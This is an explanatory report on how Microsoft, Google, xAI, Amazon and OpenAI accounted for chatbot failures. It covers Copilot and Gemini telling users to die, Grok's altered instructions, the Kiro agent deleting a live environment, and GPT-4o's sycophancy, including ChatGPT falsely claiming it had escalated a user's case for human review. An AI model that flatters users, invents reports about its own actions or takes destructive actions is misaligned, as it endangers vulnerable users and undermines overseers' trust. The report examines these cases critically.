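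Tay came back online a week after its launch. Microsoft said that it had been "inadvertently activated" during testing, according to Alphr's *Microsoft briefly reinstates Tay* (2016). Meyer's *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (2016) reports that the chatbot posted about taking drugs in front of the police and got stuck talking to itself and several other accounts at high speed. An attack on one vulnerability does not explain that failure. Microsoft soon switched Tay off again and eventually abandoned it.

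Lee's post still compares well with many later ones. He blamed the attackers, but he also apologized, called the vulnerability a "critical oversight" and took "full responsibility" for not foreseeing it. In Coombs's terms, the post combined an excuse with an apology.

Microsoft gave a similar explanation eight years later, with less of an apology. In February 2024, people posted disturbing replies from Copilot, the successor to the Bing chatbot Sydney, whose hostility Microsoft had blamed on long conversations. One user told Copilot that emojis caused them "extreme pain" because of post-traumatic stress disorder and asked it not to use any. Copilot used several and added, "I don't care if you live or die." Microsoft said that it had strengthened its filters and that the behavior was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" and was "not something people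 will experience when using the service as intended" (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue*).

Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, disputed this, saying "there wasn't anything particularly sneaky or tricky" about his prompt. He had asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". It first encouraged him to live, then wrote that maybe he had nothing to live for, and finished with a devil emoji. BTW Media reported that he had been deliberately testing Copilot's limits.

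Microsoft could therefore fairly call Fraser a tester. But its statement was about the prompts, and a person in danger might sincerely ask the same question about suicide. Fraser's motive doesn't make the reply less dangerous to that person.

The emoji prompt is harder to judge. Jacob Roach, reporting for Digital Trends' *'Take this as a threat'*, tried versions of it 20 or more times in Copilot's informal "Creative" mode. The reply turned hostile whenever Copilot used an emoji in its first paragraph, and only then. Roach described his attempts as trying to break the chatbot and thought normal users should not run into the problem, which supports Microsoft's account. But the prompt only asked Copilot not to use emojis. It didn't tell Copilot to ignore a rule or play a villain, so "bypass" is an odd word for it.

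A likely explanation is that Copilot was staying consistent with what it had already written. When a user asks for no emojis for medical reasons and the reply contains one anyway, the reply reads as if someone careless or cruel wrote it, and more cruelty becomes a plausible continuation. If so, the flaw was in how Copilot recovered from a mistake, and a filter that blocks this kind of prompt would hide the flaw without fixing it. Microsoft did not publish enough information to confirm or rule this out.

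OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024), an AI-written database entry, repeats Microsoft's explanation, giving the cause as "prompt injection techniques that bypassed safety filters". It leaves out that Fraser denied using such techniques.

Even so, provoked and spontaneous outputs are different. If a chatbot repeats a sentence the user dictated, that shows little about what it would tell anyone else. A threat at the end of a long role-play reveals more, and a threat in reply to an ordinary question reveals the most. Companies can measure how often the behavior follows the special prompt and how often it follows a plain one, but Microsoft gave neither rate. If threats followed 40 percent of emoji prompts and one in a million ordinary conversations, Microsoft's account would be mostly right, although a widely used product would still produce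 some unprovoked threats every day.

### "Nonsensical" and "looping": Google on Gemini

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, asked Gemini about the problems of older adults for a homework assignment. In reply to one question, it told him he was "not needed" and asked him to "please die". Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses, and this is an example". The company also said that the reply had broken its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones.

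Google quickly acknowledged the behavior and did not blame Reddy. Anyone could read the full conversation through a sharing link, so a claim that he had provoked the reply would have been easy to check. The weak part of Google's statement was its description of the reply as "non-sensical". The reply was unrelated to the question, but it was grammatical, coherent and addressed to a human reader. Reddy and his sister told CBS that they considered it more serious than nonsense, and worried about what it could do to someone who was alone and already thinking of self-harm.

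Google also used the word instead of giving a cause. All language models sometimes produce irrelevant text, but that doesn't explain why this text was abusive or why Google's safety filters let it through. Google did not say how often such replies occurred or what action it had taken, so readers couldn't tell whether it had found a fault or only blocked similar wording.

In mid-2025 users posted outputs in which Gemini, after failing at programming tasks, called itself a failure and then repeated "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. In August Logan Kilpatrick, who had moved from OpenAI to Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and joked that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day".

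This explanation fits its case better, because the repetition was visible in the screenshots. Language models can fall into loops because each repetition makes another more likely. If the chance that one more line follows is *p*, the average length of the run is

1 / (1 − *p*)

The phrase appears twice on average when *p* is 50 percent, and 100 times when it is 99 percent. A loop can therefore fill a screen with apparent despair by repeating one gloomy sentence, and Kilpatrick's joke was a reasonable way to discourage people from reading it as suffering.

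But a loop can repeat any sentence, so it doesn't explain why Gemini began to insult itself, which is what had alarmed people. Some users guessed that the model had learned such lines from frustrated programmers' comments. That is plausible, but Google did not publish a diagnosis that would confirm or rule it out.

Google also told reporters that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic. That figure is only an upper limit. The actual rate could be one request in ten million or one in 200, which would be a serious defect in a product with hundreds of millions of users. "Traffic" might also mean messages, conversations or requests from other companies' software.

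### "An unauthorized modification": xAI on Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The next day, xAI announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's hidden instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its "core values".

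The explanation was credible. A sudden change in behavior across unrelated conversations points to the product layer, and xAI gave the time of the modification to within minutes. But only xAI could check whether the person who made it had permission. The company did not name the employee, give a motive or explain how one person could alter a public product at night without approval. In Coombs's terms, calling the modification "unauthorized" makes the company look like a victim of tampering, even though the tampering came from inside.

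It was also the second such explanation in three months. In February, users had found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture had made the change without asking. Two unapproved changes suggest a weak review process more than a problem with individual employees.

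In May xAI promised to review every change to Grok's instructions, monitor Grok around the clock and publish the instructions on GitHub. Publication let outsiders see in early July that xAI had added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders could also see that xAI removed the line that day.

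The company's explanation changed over the following days. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok had started the antisemitism, with no bigoted posts earlier in the thread. On July 12 xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and said that an update to the software around the model, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI quoted the instructions it held responsible, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

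This was xAI's most informative statement because it included how long the problem lasted, which component was involved, and exact wording that others could test. xAI also partly corrected Musk by acknowledging that it had told Grok to match users' tone, although users had supplied some of the extremist material. The company did not explain who had approved those instructions or why the monitoring it promised in May took so long to catch the result.

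xAI did much worse a few months later. From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. When journalists asked for comment, xAI's press address sent an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

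A person had asked for every picture, so blaming users was fair in one respect. But the product allowed users to get them from Grok without any trick, on a site where anyone, including the victims, could see the results.

Some news outlets reported that Grok had apologized. Grok wrote the apology only because a user told it to, and another user got it to write a defiant refusal to apologize. A chatbot's text about its own misconduct is output like any other, so it doesn't commit the company to anything and isn't evidence of what the company knows.

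X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, and five days later announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk's denial could be true alongside that estimate, but it covered only nudity and so didn't address most complaints, which were about children and adults in sexualized clothing or poses. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the new limits still got sexualized pictures of people, even though they had told it those people did not consent.

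### "User error": Amazon on Kiro

Amazon's case began with employees instead of customers. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud division in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes to a live system, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption affected a service in one region that customers use to track their costs.

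Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". An engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called AI's involvement a coincidence. Amazon also disputed the event's importance, pointing out that it had affected a single service and that no customers had asked about it.

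The permissions were one cause of the outage, since tighter ones would have prevented the agent from deleting anything important. The decision to delete a working system was another. A person with the same permissions could have made that decision, but most experienced engineers would have looked for a smaller repair first. "Any tool could do this" is true of what the permissions allowed, but it is little evidence of how likely each tool is to do it.

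The "user" in this statement was an Amazon employee. This excuse is unusual because Coombs's theory predicts that people blame an organization more for preventable human error than for a technical fault. Amazon chose it anyway, probably because it sells Kiro to other companies. Blaming the engineer damaged Amazon's reputation for careful operations but protected the product.

After the outage, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems, a change that supports both accounts. The review would prevent mistakes by people as well as agents, so it is consistent with "user error". It also means Amazon no longer thought one engineer's approval was a sufficient check on what Kiro might do.

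### Why the statements are so guarded

Companies have good reasons for saying little. In the first day or two, they often don't know the cause. Boris Cherny, for example, answered complaints about Claude Code within hours, but had to revise his explanation the same day after reading users' transcripts. Reporters also set deadlines too short for a proper investigation, and will write that a company "did not respond" if it waits.

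A company that doesn't yet know why its model produced an output has good reason not to name a cause, but that doesn't justify offering a convenient one. Coombs advises organizations to avoid denial whenever their responsibility is unclear, because later evidence may show that they were responsible. Before it knows the cause, a company can still confirm that the output is real, tell people what to do in the meantime and promise an explanation by a certain date.

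Legal risk also limits what companies say. Coombs notes that managers hesitate to apologize because of legal concerns, and the lawsuit over OpenAI's reply to Jane Doe shows that even a sympathetic email can become evidence. The concern is greatest when the harm is serious, so the people who most deserve an explanation may get the most cautious one. There is much less legal risk in disclosing technical facts, such as the date of a change, unless those facts suggest negligence.

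Security can also justify silence for a while. If Microsoft had described Tay's vulnerability while the chatbot was still running, more people would have exploited it. Security was a weak reason for silence once Tay was permanently offline.

According to Coombs, organizations that communicate actively in a crisis see their reputation and stock price fall more sharply at first than those that say little, but then recover faster and more strongly. An executive worried about the next week may still prefer to say little.

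### What a reader can check

The first thing to look for is a plain confirmation that the output was real and came from the company's system. Google gave one for the "please die" output. A statement that the company "takes safety seriously" or "is always improving" confirms neither point. The speaker also matters, because an engineer's post may be more candid than a press statement but is easier for the company to disown.

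The explanation should then account for the part of the behavior that alarmed people. Each common explanation calls for different evidence:

| Explanation | What the company could publish | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Users provoked it | How often the behavior follows ordinary prompts | Whether the full conversation contains a trick, and whether a plain version of the prompt also works |
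| The output was nonsense | The cause, and why the filters missed it | Whether the text is really meaningless or only out of place |
| It was a bug | The faulty component, the dates and the share of users affected | Whether reports begin and end on those dates |
| Someone made an unauthorized change | The old and new instructions, and how the change passed review | Whether the company has given the same explanation before |
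| A user made a mistake | The permissions, the warnings and the action the AI chose | Whether the repair changes only the user's role or also limits the AI |

Figures are hard to interpret without a denominator and a time period. "Rare" or "a small number of prompts" could describe ten conversations or ten million. The exact wording of a denial also matters, because a company can truthfully deny nudity when the complaint is about sexualized images, or deny changing a model after changing its instructions.

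Promises are the easiest part of a company's statement to check later, if they are specific. Outsiders can't check a claim like "We have taken action" because they don't know what the action was. When xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, anyone could see whether it had done so. Two months later, people used the published instructions to question xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts.

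## How did OpenAI respond to reports of flattery and delusion?

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI received two kinds of reports about GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some users complained that it showered them with absurd praise. Others had come to believe, with its encouragement, that they had made world-changing discoveries. Both problems involve sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI withdrew the update that prompted the complaints about praise within four days and published a detailed explanation three days later. It did not publicly admit that GPT-4o had mishandled delusions until August.

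### The version that won the tests

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and A/B tested the best few on some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that a version called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

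The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because its replies pushed too hard to keep conversations going and its praise was excessive. OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day, when Altman announced that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users noticed the flattery right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT wrote, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew," in an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* took from Bloomberg. Altman answered one complaint with "Yeah it glazes too much. Will fix", as Milton (2026) recounts in *Man vs. Machine*. ("Glazing" is slang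 for excessive praise.)

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

These complaints were unusually easy to act on because they began right after a known change, and anyone could check for the behavior by asking one silly question. They also contradicted the A/B tests, though both could be accurate, since most people may well have enjoyed HH's answers while a smaller number recognized what was wrong with them.

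### How users' approval got into the training

OpenAI gave its account of what caused the flattery in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After a model's first round of training, the company refines it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

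The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the score of an answer is

score = (1 − *w*) × *P* + *w* × *F*

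where *P* is the primary signal, *F* is how much users are likely to approve, and *w* is the weight on approval. An honest answer has *P* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.4. A flattering one has *P* = 0.5 and *F* = 0.9.

| Weight on approval (invented) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If the weight starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.1, training still favors the honest answer after either change alone, but begins to favor flattery after both. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

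OpenAI did not publish the actual weights it used in training, so outsiders can't check its explanation in detail. But employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a consistent account, saying that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The A/B tests gave no warning because they measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on those measures. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its written rules for models discouraged the behavior. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

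### Two posts in four days

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company admitted that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It noted that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". That is true, but it makes the flaw sound partly like a matter of taste. Someone who asks for praise of an eating disorder needs something other than praise, whatever personality they prefer ChatGPT to have.

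Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" but found it notable that OpenAI had published anything on its news site about a fault in ChatGPT's personality. A user on OpenAI's forum objected in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that talk of improving the model's personality "sidesteps the core concern", and asked when people would learn how the model differed from day to day.

The May 2 post answered much of this. OpenAI gave the dates, described the new reward signal and admitted that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. It said it had launched the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it, and that this was "the wrong call". No outsider could have discovered that the company had overruled its testers. The admission is one of the more believable parts of the account because it made OpenAI look worse.

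Accounts differ on how clearly staff raised concerns about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but OpenAI's post gives the impression of a vaguer warning than the employees described.

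OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and invite volunteers to try some updates early. It admitted that it had not announced the April update properly because it expected the effect to be subtle, and promised to announce even subtle changes in future. Its 2026 release notes provide some public evidence on that last promise, as they include small changes to the style and tone of GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant. The promise to block launches is harder to check from outside.

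### Reports that looked like praise

The delusion reports had started earlier, in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar".

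These reports described a serious flaw, but the users who sent them were not complaining. A user whom a chatbot has just called a genius is more likely to click thumbs-up than thumbs-down. Some of the worst conversations would therefore tend to be rated as successes, and OpenAI used such ratings to train the April update.

OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was also not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In March a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had advised her son, who was having a "delusional breakdown", to stop taking his medication. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, the agency received seven complaints about chatbots causing or worsening delusions and paranoia.

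The April rollback did not solve the sycophancy problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described it in both posts as more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. Neither post mentioned this choice, so readers could reasonably have concluded that the sycophancy was gone, when OpenAI had removed only the most obvious case.

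### Allan Brooks's report

On May 6, a week after the rollback, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about pi. Milton writes that within 36 messages, the chatbot told Brooks he had "pierced the veil". Over the next 19 days, it convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics and broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and he wrote to security agencies to warn them. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was delusional, and the first time it answered, "Not even remotely crazy."

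Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing in his discovery. Gemini had also praised it at first. On May 24 he described it again, this time as a neutral hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked for a status report a few hours later, it told him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole exchange, more than a million words, with Brooks's permission, and recounts these replies in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

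None of this had happened, because ChatGPT has no means of starting a human review. Its claims were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. He told Nolan (2025), in an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he had asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

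This invented report could have kept the user from sending a real one, since someone who believes that the company is already investigating has little reason to write to it. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. He had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks was skeptical enough to contact support himself. He wrote that he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", described a severe psychological impact and offered full transcripts. He also warned that others might come to harm before they could get away. After some automated messages, OpenAI explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

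Brooks answered that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked that it be escalated to the Trust and Safety team or the lawyers. The next reply gave general information about chatbots making mistakes and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

Milton quotes a better reply, from a support employee who gave no surname. The employee acknowledged the "psychological impact" and said the case went beyond typical errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Milton places this reply before Brooks approached a lawyer in June. If that order is right, someone writing for OpenAI privately conceded a failure of its safeguards about two months before the company publicly admitted anything similar. It is unclear whether the employee had investigated or was only repeating Brooks's complaint sympathetically. Like the reply Jane Doe received later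 that year, it was serious in tone but led to no action that Brooks could see.

### What OpenAI's own tools could have found

Adler then used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to test one conversation of more than 200 messages from the transcript. OpenAI had built the classifiers with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released them publicly earlier in 2025. They labeled 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages in the conversation as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91 percent as affirming that he was unique.

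Those striking numbers need to be compared with the same percentages for ordinary conversations. A polite assistant often agrees with its users, and a request for help with a shopping list gives it little to dispute. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how well the classifiers would have picked out Brooks from millions of other users. Adler also chose a conversation he already knew had gone badly. Milton's judgment that OpenAI "had everything it needed" to prevent the delusion is therefore too strong.

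The results make a stronger case against the support desk, because Brooks had written in and OpenAI did not need to find him among hundreds of millions of users. An employee with permission to run the classifiers on the conversation he reported would quickly have had evidence that his description was accurate. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it was using the classifiers at all.

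OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved "an earlier version of ChatGPT" and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. It did not address its support staff's messages to Brooks, a problem that changing the model would not fix.

### From a stock reply to an admission

When reporters began covering cases of delusion among ChatGPT users in mid-2025, OpenAI repeatedly sent them the same statement. In it, the company said ChatGPT could feel "more responsive and personal than prior technologies, especially for vulnerable individuals", and that it was working to reduce ways ChatGPT might "reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". Landymore reports in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* that OpenAI used this statement for more than a month, whether the case involved a death, a jailing or a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

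Companies often can't discuss individual users for privacy reasons. But the word "existing" in the statement also suggested that the behavior began with the user and that ChatGPT only made it worse. That may be accurate for people who were already ill, but it fits Brooks's case poorly.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI wrote that there had been rare instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and promised to get better at detecting distress. A critic of chatbots writing in Psychiatric Times (2025) called the admission "surprising and encouraging", though doubts about OpenAI's sincerity remained.

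This was a real acknowledgement, because OpenAI named the model and the behavior, but it made the behavior sound milder than it was in the transcripts. "Fell short in recognizing" suggests that ChatGPT only missed a warning sign, when it had told Brooks that his discoveries were real and given him new ones to believe in. OpenAI also partly minimized the problem by calling the instances rare without giving a number.

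In the same post, OpenAI said it did not aim to hold people's attention but did track whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits had also counted in favor of HH. They do not show whether a person came back because the tool worked or because it flattered them.

Later that month, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This statement was more informative than the August 4 post because it described a condition under which the failure occurs. It also fits Brooks's case, since his conversation ran for weeks.

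### What "rare" means with 800 million users

OpenAI published numbers on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated how many of its users showed signs of three problems in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the first figure works out as

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
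|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and almost 3 million, if they do not overlap at all.

OpenAI called conversations of this kind "extremely rare". That is fair as a share of all use, since about one user in 1,400 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and one message in 10,000 did. But it is misleading as a description of the company's task, because that share of users amounts to 560,000 people. Reviewing each of them for ten minutes would take about 2,300 full-time reviewers for that category alone.

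OpenAI's figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of these users would have had psychosis or mania anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The true number harmed is presumably larger than 50, but OpenAI's figures are not evidence that it is anywhere near 560,000.

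The estimates could also be wrong by a wide margin, as OpenAI acknowledged. Suppose that only 0.03 percent of users show these signs and the detection system catches 80 percent of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,200 other users, it would flag about 0.07 percent of all users, and nearly two thirds of those flags would be false alarms. The system could also miss many people who never say anything obvious. OpenAI's post described this problem in a footnote but gave no error rates.

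The danger also depends on how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in this state. OpenAI published only a relative figure, saying that its latest update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent compared with the August 15 version. That could mean a fall from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. If each of the 560,000 people had one such conversation a week, ChatGPT would respond badly in about 39,000 of them at the 7 percent rate and about 3,900 at the 0.7 percent rate.

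OpenAI tested the new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations. It behaved as OpenAI wanted 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who compared answers found 39 percent fewer undesired responses from the new version than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also disclosed that its experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the right answer was uncertain.

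OpenAI designed the tests, defined success and chose what to publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warned that AI companies tend to share information suggesting that "they are on top of mental health impacts". Outside tests give the company some support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in a comparison by Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, although it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that the newer ChatGPT model and Claude tried to calm the situation, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions.

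Outside researchers rarely have access to more than a few real conversations. For their study of delusional "spirals", Haber, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. Such logs can show how a spiral develops, but only a company can estimate how common spirals are.

### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025, after users protested against the switch to GPT-5, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

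OpenAI faced opposing demands from users over GPT-4o. Altman said that "some users really love" the model but that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want", according to The Decoder. Some people may have belonged to both groups. After protests, OpenAI restored the model within weeks of admitting that it had fallen short on delusions. But from September it sent sensitive messages to a safer model, even when the user had selected GPT-4o.

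OpenAI was also under increasing commercial pressure. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal in a linked memo was to raise the number of daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. The company therefore still had a strong reason to value a chatbot that people enjoyed, though the memo doesn't show that it weakened any safeguard to reach that goal.

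OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, including some to save it. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the model remained available to other companies' software through the API.

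The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-written database entry, attributes GPT-4o's retirement to concern about psychological risks and reports eight lawsuits at that point. That explanation is plausible, but the timing alone can't confirm it, because OpenAI retired several other models on the same day.

### Did OpenAI do better than its rivals?

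OpenAI handled the flattery complaints better than most companies handled similar reports. It removed the update in four days and published a full explanation within a week. Anthropic took six weeks to publish one postmortem on Claude and seven to publish another, although its faults were harder to find. Google never published a diagnosis of Gemini's "please die" reply. xAI explained Grok's praise of Hitler as quickly as OpenAI explained the flattery, but it did not disclose who had approved the instructions, whereas OpenAI admitted it had made a bad decision.

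OpenAI's October figures also disclosed much more than the upper limit Google gave for the loops in which Gemini insulted itself. OpenAI published the share of users in each group, which let journalists calculate the embarrassing figure of 560,000 users. A company that wanted only to minimize the problem would have called it "rare" and published no figures.

OpenAI's response to the delusion reports was much less impressive. Its August admission came about five months after the emails to Altman, and its figures came about three months after that. Part of the delay is understandable because a delusion develops over weeks in a private conversation, whereas a flattering answer fits in a screenshot. The person having the delusion may also be grateful for the conversation, and engineers cannot reproduce the problem by typing one question. To measure it, OpenAI had to develop new definitions and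 work with clinicians, which took longer than a rollback.

That doesn't explain why OpenAI waited to say it had a problem. By early May it knew about the March emails, had withdrawn an update because it made ChatGPT sycophantic, and had written that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health. Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was just beginning then, and OpenAI could have told users that long conversations sometimes reinforced false beliefs, even though it didn't yet know how often.

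OpenAI changed how it looks for such cases. It now searches conversations for suicide and self-harm, can alert parents when a child plans self-harm, and has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. These changes help people who never write to the company. OpenAI's 2025 posts on sycophancy and distress do not describe any new way to report a problem to the company, or any training for the support staff who answer reports. Jane Doe's warning about her ex-boyfriend arrived in November, after those posts.

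### The lawsuits

Brooks sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and rushed GPT-4o to market in May 2024 after too little testing. OpenAI has said it "didn't cut corners" on safety at that launch. The company had not yet filed a defense when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. It called Brooks's experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was continuing to improve ChatGPT.

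Some facts are hardly in dispute, since Brooks has the transcripts and support emails and OpenAI has confirmed that ChatGPT could not report itself. These facts don't settle whether OpenAI is legally responsible for his losses. The complaint emphasizes the 2024 launch, which looks like a weak point because OpenAI had updated GPT-4o's personality several times before Brooks asked about pi. OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers in April 2025 is better evidence of carelessness, but it concerned HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn before that conversation. Its decision to restore GG despite its known sycophancy may be the most relevant.

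In the Raine case, OpenAI has argued that the boy's own misuse of ChatGPT contributed to his death and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, but discouraged him from telling his family and gave instructions for tying a noose. Because a chatbot can do all of these things in one long conversation, the number of times it urged him to seek help doesn't settle whether its other answers caused harm.

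More lawsuits followed in 2026, and their claims are so far allegations. In July, Harrison Dupré's *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (2026) reported a claim that ChatGPT had stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died after walking onto a highway. The same month, a California man alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and contributed to a suicide attempt. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's false beliefs about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him.

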